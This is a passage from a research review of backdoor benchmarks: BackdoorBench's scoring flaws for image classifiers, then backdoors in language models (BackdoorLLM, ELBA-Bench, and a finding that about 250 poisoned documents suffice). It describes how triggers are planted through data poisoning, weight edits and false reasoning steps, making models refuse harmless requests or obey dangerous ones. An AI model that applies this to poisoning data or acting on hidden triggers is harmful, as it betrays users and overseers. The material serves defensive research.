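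Reported accuracy losses can also mislead for normally trained models, because they may include harm that a defense would do even without a backdoor to remove. On never-poisoned BadNets twins, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU by 5.70. SAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.70 points but the poisoned victims' by only 1.39. Both I-BAU and SAU train a model to resist artificially generated disturbances, which can evidently harm it whether or not it has a backdoor. ABL lowered the twins' accuracy by 33 points because nearly all the images it unlearned were clean.

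### Cheap defenses that leave the backdoor in place

Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less and the model lost no more than 20 points of clean accuracy. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD met this standard in all 33 runs against BadNets.

These defenses met the strict limit in only 1 of 69 runs against four other attacks: Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. FTrojanNN hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, and Refool adds a reflection. The strictness of the limit matters for fine-pruning, because it left Blended with an average attack success rate (ASR) of only 13%. It matters less for NAD and fine-tuning, which left averages of 68% and 88%. ANP removed Blended in 6 of 8 runs but lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7 points.

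The learning rate affects backdoor removal too. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in only 15 of 33 runs when the BadNets victim models were trained with WaNet's schedule.

ANP has a different problem, because it sets its pruning threshold using ASR, which a real defender can't measure. In the July 2025 code that Xu and colleagues examined, ANP tries a range of thresholds and, among those that keep clean accuracy within 10% of its starting value, picks the one with the lowest ASR. They tried a rule that ignores ASR and prunes as much as the accuracy limit allows. This gave the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned models, so ANP's results against actual backdoors would change little. On the BadNets twins, however, the loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

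### What still holds

The 2022 BackdoorBench paper lists the unusual schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A defender who receives a model trained on that schedule can improve it by fine-tuning, but it is a mistake to credit the improvement to backdoor removal or to compare it with results for other attacks.

Rankings of defenses against a single attack barely change, because they all start from the same victim model. Giving WaNet the default schedule reversed the DER order of only 3 of 28 pairs of defenses, and none of those pairs had differed reliably across seeds on the original victims. Xu and colleagues also rescored 12 defenses on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 10% poisoning, using a clean model as the reference. Only defenses with nearly equal scores changed places, and ANP stayed first.

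The researchers wrote down predictions before running most of their new experiments, though they kept the files themselves and used no outside registry. Several predictions failed:

- Four predictions about lower poisoning ratios count as failures because most backdoors did not form at 1%. The schedule had the expected effect at 5%.
- They expected the accuracy cost to rise with the poisoning ratio for BadNets, but it fell. They then predicted a fall for Blended and LF, and it rose.
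- On VGG-19, fine-tuned twins ended up as much as 1.7 points apart, although the researchers had expected them to reach nearly the same accuracy wherever they started.

These failures weaken the broader explanation that fine-tuning brings every model to one fixed level of accuracy, but they don't undermine the main result that the schedule can turn a loss of accuracy into a gain.

### One run per score

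The public leaderboard reports a single run for each combination of attack and defense. In 3 of 11 WaNet runs with the original schedule, the backdoor formed poorly, with ASRs of 37%, 64% and 75%, compared with 94–99% in the other eight. Clean accuracy looked normal in all 11. Anyone who trains one WaNet victim this way therefore has roughly a one in four chance of testing defenses on a weak backdoor, and will notice only by checking the ASR first. With the default schedule, the backdoor formed well in all 11 runs.

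Defenses also vary between runs. Neural Cleanse removed BadNets in 8 of 11 runs. For *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A small gap between two single-run scores may therefore be due to chance.

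### Tests on larger images

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defense papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. They report that 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they write that these defenses were tested "only" on those two datasets, but they omit "only" in their introduction. The introduction is probably right, since they also found that most defenses were tested on three datasets. About 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K.

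They also found that 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and tries to get around it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments, using about 15 defenses, five attacks and four network architectures. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked well. It looks for clean images in a poisoned dataset before training, and it kept the ASR at 1% or less with clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. The other defenses left the backdoor active, ruined clean accuracy, or failed to finish. BackdoorBench did not test defenses on ImageNet, so its scores don't reflect these failures.

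Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings in its official code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Results can also differ greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-100, Metasift left models with an average clean accuracy of only 9–13%. The ImageNet results show how these defenses perform with their default settings, but careful tuning might improve some of them.

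The experiments also included models trained without poisoned data. On CIFAR-100, these models averaged 40% clean accuracy after I-BAU and 68% after NAD. In the 2026 audit, I-BAU also reduced accuracy far more than NAD on the unpoisoned counterparts of backdoored models. Abad and colleagues had already recommended that every defense paper report results on unpoisoned models.

They say BackdoorBench evaluates 12 defenses, which appears to be an error. The 2022 version tested nine defenses, and the 2024 version tested 16 defenses and 12 attacks.

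### What a low attack success rate leaves open

ASR measures how a model responds to one trigger, usually right after the defense. It doesn't show whether a slightly different trigger would still work, and in the benchmark's own tests, some backdoors responded to triggers the attacker never used in training. ASR also doesn't show whether the backdoor would return if someone trained the defended model further, for example to adapt it to a new task.

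A low ASR can also mean that the defense ruined the model. Xu and colleagues found 48 runs of RNP, a pruning defense, in which the ASR was below 5% only because the network no longer worked. BackdoorBench reports clean accuracy beside ASR, so readers can spot such cases, but a count of low ASRs would include them.

Conversely, a model can respond to a trigger without having a backdoor. SIG's wave pattern sent up to 21% of triggered images to the target class in models whose training data included only ten poisoned images, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern itself. NPD, a defense that adds a small trained layer to the network, even created the response it was supposed to remove, leaving three never-poisoned twins with ASRs between 64% and 99%.

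### Stealth beyond image quality

None of BackdoorBench's main scores measures stealth, meaning how hard an attack is to detect. Researchers often judge stealth by how little the trigger changes the picture, but a defender can also look for traces inside the model. Only 9 of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed report any measure of stealth.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten attacks in three ways. It compares images with and without the trigger, checks whether triggered images form a separate group in the network's internal representations, and looks for individual parts of the network that respond strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence. The table summarizes how conspicuous each kind of attack tended to be.

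| Attacks | In the image | In internal representations | In the network's parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, Blended | Low to mixed | High | High |
| WaNet, BPP | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend (designed to blend in with clean images inside the network) | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Narcissus, Grond (leave labels correct) | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| DFST, DFBA (attacker controls training or edits the model) | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

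No group of attacks was inconspicuous in all three ways. WaNet and BPP barely change the picture but can leave clear traces inside the model, while Grond does roughly the opposite. Different image measures can also give conflicting results for the same trigger. For example, a small patch makes only a small total change to the image but changes a few pixels a great deal.

An attack can also look stealthy because it failed. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an ASR of only 30%, so weak traces inside the model may reflect a weak backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues therefore advise reading stealth measures together with ASR. Their results for internal representations were similar on two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, but differed more on a vision transformer.

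BackdoorBench users can already make some of these checks. The benchmark's code repository includes an image-quality tool, as well as tools that map a network's internal representations, measure how much each neuron's response changes when the trigger is present, and estimate how sensitive each neuron is to changes in its input.

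## How has BackdoorBench grown, and what exists for language models?

BackdoorBench has grown from 17 methods in 2022 to 52, but the group's main comparison of attacks with defenses includes only 28 of them. Published counts differ because they refer to different versions and sometimes to different things.

| Version | Attacks in the code | Defenses in the code | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
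| Conference paper, 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 (planned) |
| Preprint, January 2024 | 16 | 27 | 11,492 |
| Preprint, July 2024 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| Journal version, August 2025 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| Code repository's front page, November 2025 | 16 | 28 | No total given |

Wu and colleagues published the journal version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. It has 23 analysis tools, up from 18 in the preprints and 5 in 2022.

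Comparing the lists of methods shows why the last two rows of the table differ. In July 2024, Wu and colleagues counted STRIP twice because it can look for triggered images either before training or when the model is in use, so their list has 31 different defenses. The repository's front page lists 28 because it omits FREAK, AEVA and SCALE-UP.

It also omits four attacks that would make the benchmark harder: Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman. Adap-Blend and BELT are designed to evade existing defenses, TaCT's trigger works only on images from chosen classes, and Marksman lets the attacker pick the target class when using the backdoor. The main comparison cannot include any of the four, because Wu and colleagues had already reported its 12 attacks and 11,492 evaluations in January 2024, before adding them.

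### The 11,492 evaluations

The 2024 comparison runs 12 attacks against 16 defenses at five poisoning ratios, on four datasets and four network architectures:

12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360

The group kept the datasets it used in 2022 but replaced most of the networks. It kept PreAct-ResNet18, replaced the plain VGG-19 with a version that has batch normalization (layers that rescale the signals inside a network), and added ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

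The 11,492 reported evaluations are about 75% of the possible total. Wu and colleagues give no reason for the missing 3,868, but two known limits may explain some of them.

As in 2022, LC and SIG run out of target-class images at the two highest poisoning ratios on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.5% of the data, they run out at the three highest. This rules out 640 combinations across all defenses and networks. ANP, EP and BNP use information from batch normalization layers, which ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 normally lack. If the group skipped these defenses on both networks, 1,440 combinations would be missing for that reason. Allowing for overlap, the two limits would account for 2,020 missing results, or about half the gap.

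Even a complete grid would cover only 192 of the 640 possible pairs of 20 attacks and 32 defenses, so the group may not have published a comparison for every method in the code.

### Leaderboard, models and license

The project website has a leaderboard, documentation and a collection of trained models. Users choose a dataset, network, attack, defense and poisoning ratio, then download the matching files. For attacks such as WaNet and Input-Aware, the files also include extra images that the attack used during training.

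Wu and colleagues say on the repository's front page that the leaderboard covers all attacks against all defenses. In their 2024 paper, they say more cautiously that it shows every attack-defense pair they have evaluated.

The code is available under a Creative Commons license (CC BY-NC 4.0) that lets people copy and change it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. A company would need separate permission to use it in a paid model-checking service.

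The group has kept the project going, though it is unclear from the available record how actively. On BackdoorBench's website, the group promises to continuously update the methods and leaderboard and invites outside contributions. After the download link for the backdoored models stopped working, the group shared the files at a new address. The code that Xu and colleagues audited dates from July 2025.

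### Who uses it

Xu and colleagues counted 252 papers that cite either the 2022 paper or its extended version. Of the 48 defense papers they read in full, 13 reuse the benchmark's victim models. The citation count therefore overstates how often researchers test on BackdoorBench, but a flaw in the shared models, such as the under-trained WaNet victims, can still spread to other papers.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of ways to remove backdoors, reports 122,236 runs on a modified version of the toolkit, more than ten times the number in BackdoorBench's own 2024 comparison. The survey adds five defenses and tests 16 in total against eight attacks. It also varies how much data the defender has, which BackdoorBench keeps fixed in its main tests. It uses BackdoorBench's default settings for every attack, including WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, so its accuracy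 figures for these attacks probably have the same problem that Xu and colleagues found.

Wu's group also tests its own defenses on the benchmark. One is FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper as the defense effectiveness rating. It fine-tunes the model toward weights that still work well when changed slightly, which tends to shrink the weights that carry the backdoor. Another, SAU, trains the model to resist small input changes that fool both it and the original backdoored model in the same way.

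Wu co-authored the papers behind seven of the 28 defenses on the repository's front page: DBD, D-BR, D-ST, FT-SAM, NPD, SAU and AGPD. Wu's group also writes the benchmark and chooses its settings. Nothing suggests that the group favors its own methods, and anyone can rerun the code. But developers know how to set up their own methods better than other people's, so independent tests of these seven are especially useful.

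The benchmark also covers a small part of the field. Abad and colleagues criticize it for testing few defenses and making limited assumptions about what attackers can do.

### The group's own work on language

BackdoorBench's only published language tests are from 2022 and use BERT. Wu and colleagues tested two attacks, LWS and HiddenKiller, on models that classify movie-review sentiment, offensive posts and news topics, and put the code in a separate folder of the repository. Also in 2022, another team, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit devoted to backdoors in text models.

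In January 2024, Wu and colleagues said they next planned to study backdoors in large language models and to use these models to improve attacks and defenses. By July, they had widened the plan to include speech recognition, robotics, image generators and models that handle both pictures and text.

In November 2025, the front page of the main code repository still listed only image datasets and networks for images. Members of the group had published attacks on other systems. One of these, BadCLIP, targets models that link images with text, but it was not on the benchmark's list of attacks.

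### What changes when the output is free text

For an image classifier, a program can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by counting. A chatbot's reply can be any text. A program can still search for the attacker's target if it is one exact sentence, but if the attacker wants the chatbot to insult the user or help with a dangerous request, researchers have to judge whether each reply counts, usually by checking it against a list of telltale phrases or asking another language model.

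Both methods make mistakes. A phrase list may count a nonsensical reply as harmful because it contains no refusal. A judging model can misclassify a reply, and its verdicts may change with its instructions. Two benchmarks can therefore report different success rates for the same replies.

ASR also needs a baseline, because some models answer a share of dangerous requests without a trigger. A success rate of 60% with the trigger means little if the rate is 50% without it, so the increase due to the trigger is more informative.

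Robust accuracy (R-Acc) has no direct equivalent for language models, because a triggered picture of a dog has one true class, while a request for advice has many good answers. Researchers can rate the quality of the reply or compare it with a clean model's reply, but neither method gives a simple share of correct answers. A score on ordinary language tasks usually replaces clean accuracy. This makes DER hard to carry over, because it gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of accuracy.

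These difficulties disappear when a language model only has to choose a category, such as "positive" or "negative". The measures for image classifiers can then be used unchanged.

### BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench

The nearest counterpart to BackdoorBench for chatbots is *BackdoorLLM*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at NeurIPS in 2025. It comes from a different team, though its lead author, Yige Li, had earlier helped design NAD, ABL and RNP, three of the defenses in BackdoorBench.

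BackdoorLLM includes eight attacks, which differ in what the attacker changes:

| What the attacker changes | How the attack works | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Adds examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted reply | BadNets (adapted to text), VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA |
| Weights | Edits a small part of the finished model directly | BadEdit |
| Internal signals | Pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs | TA² |
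| Worked examples in the prompt | Inserts a false reasoning step that the model copies when it sees the trigger | BadChain |

The last two don't fit BackdoorBench's procedure of repairing a victim model. BadChain doesn't change the model's weights, so fine-tuning and pruning have no backdoor to remove from them.

Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on six model architectures, including versions of Llama and Mistral. The attackers' goals included making a model refuse harmless requests, comply with dangerous ones or slant its replies. The team measured success with and without the trigger, and the measurements without it provide the missing baseline.

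Poisoned training data reliably planted backdoors in these models. Larger models were harder to backdoor by editing their weights, but models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable to BadChain, probably because they are better at following the planted reasoning step. BackdoorLLM also provides seven defenses, including further fine-tuning and pruning.

*ELBA-Bench*, by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), is larger but concentrates on attacks. It covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models in more than 1,300 experiments. Liu and colleagues considered attackers who lack the resources to train a whole model. Some train a small set of added weights, while others only plant examples in the prompt. Training the added weights consistently worked better on classification tasks.

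### Image generators and other data

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoor can make it, for example, produce one fixed picture, replace an object or add a style, whereas a backdoor in a classifier only changes the predicted class.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin et al., 2025) is a benchmark for diffusion models that uses a language model that can read images to judge the results. It includes nine attacks, four defenses and three visualization tools. It is separate from BackdoorBench, although Li Liu worked on *BackdoorDM* and the extended BackdoorBench paper.

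*BackdoorMBTI*, by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024), covers images, text and audio with 11 datasets. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including BackdoorBench, don't support tests across different types of data. Their benchmark also lets users add poor-quality data and wrong labels, because real training sets contain both. BackdoorBench's main tests use datasets that are tidy and correctly labeled apart from the poison. The difference could matter for defenses such as ABL that rely on learning speed.

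### Poisoning ratio or number of poisoned examples?

BackdoorBench varies the poisoning ratio, but for large language models the number of poisoned documents may matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data, so that the trained model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

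About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At BackdoorBench's lowest poisoning ratio, 0.1%, the same training set would contain more than 150,000 poisoned documents.

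A test with a fixed poisoning ratio would therefore give the attacker far more poisoned documents as the training set grew. It could make large models look easier to attack, or miss the small attacks that are most realistic. It could also make filtering defenses look more effective than they are. In the largest of these training sets, for example, the 1% of the data that ABL sets aside would contain at least 6,000 times as much clean text as poisoned text.

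BackdoorBench's results can't show whether the number or the ratio of poisoned images matters more for image classifiers. Its largest dataset has about 2.5 times as many training images as its smallest, so a ratio of 0.1% is always between 39 and 100 images. The datasets also differ in their classes and image sizes. A clearer test would enlarge one dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, then repeat this with the ratio fixed.

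Souly and colleagues' result is also limited because gibberish is a simple goal, easy to measure, and the largest model they trained from scratch was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But they found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing chatbots to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Benchmarks for language models should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as their share of the training data.
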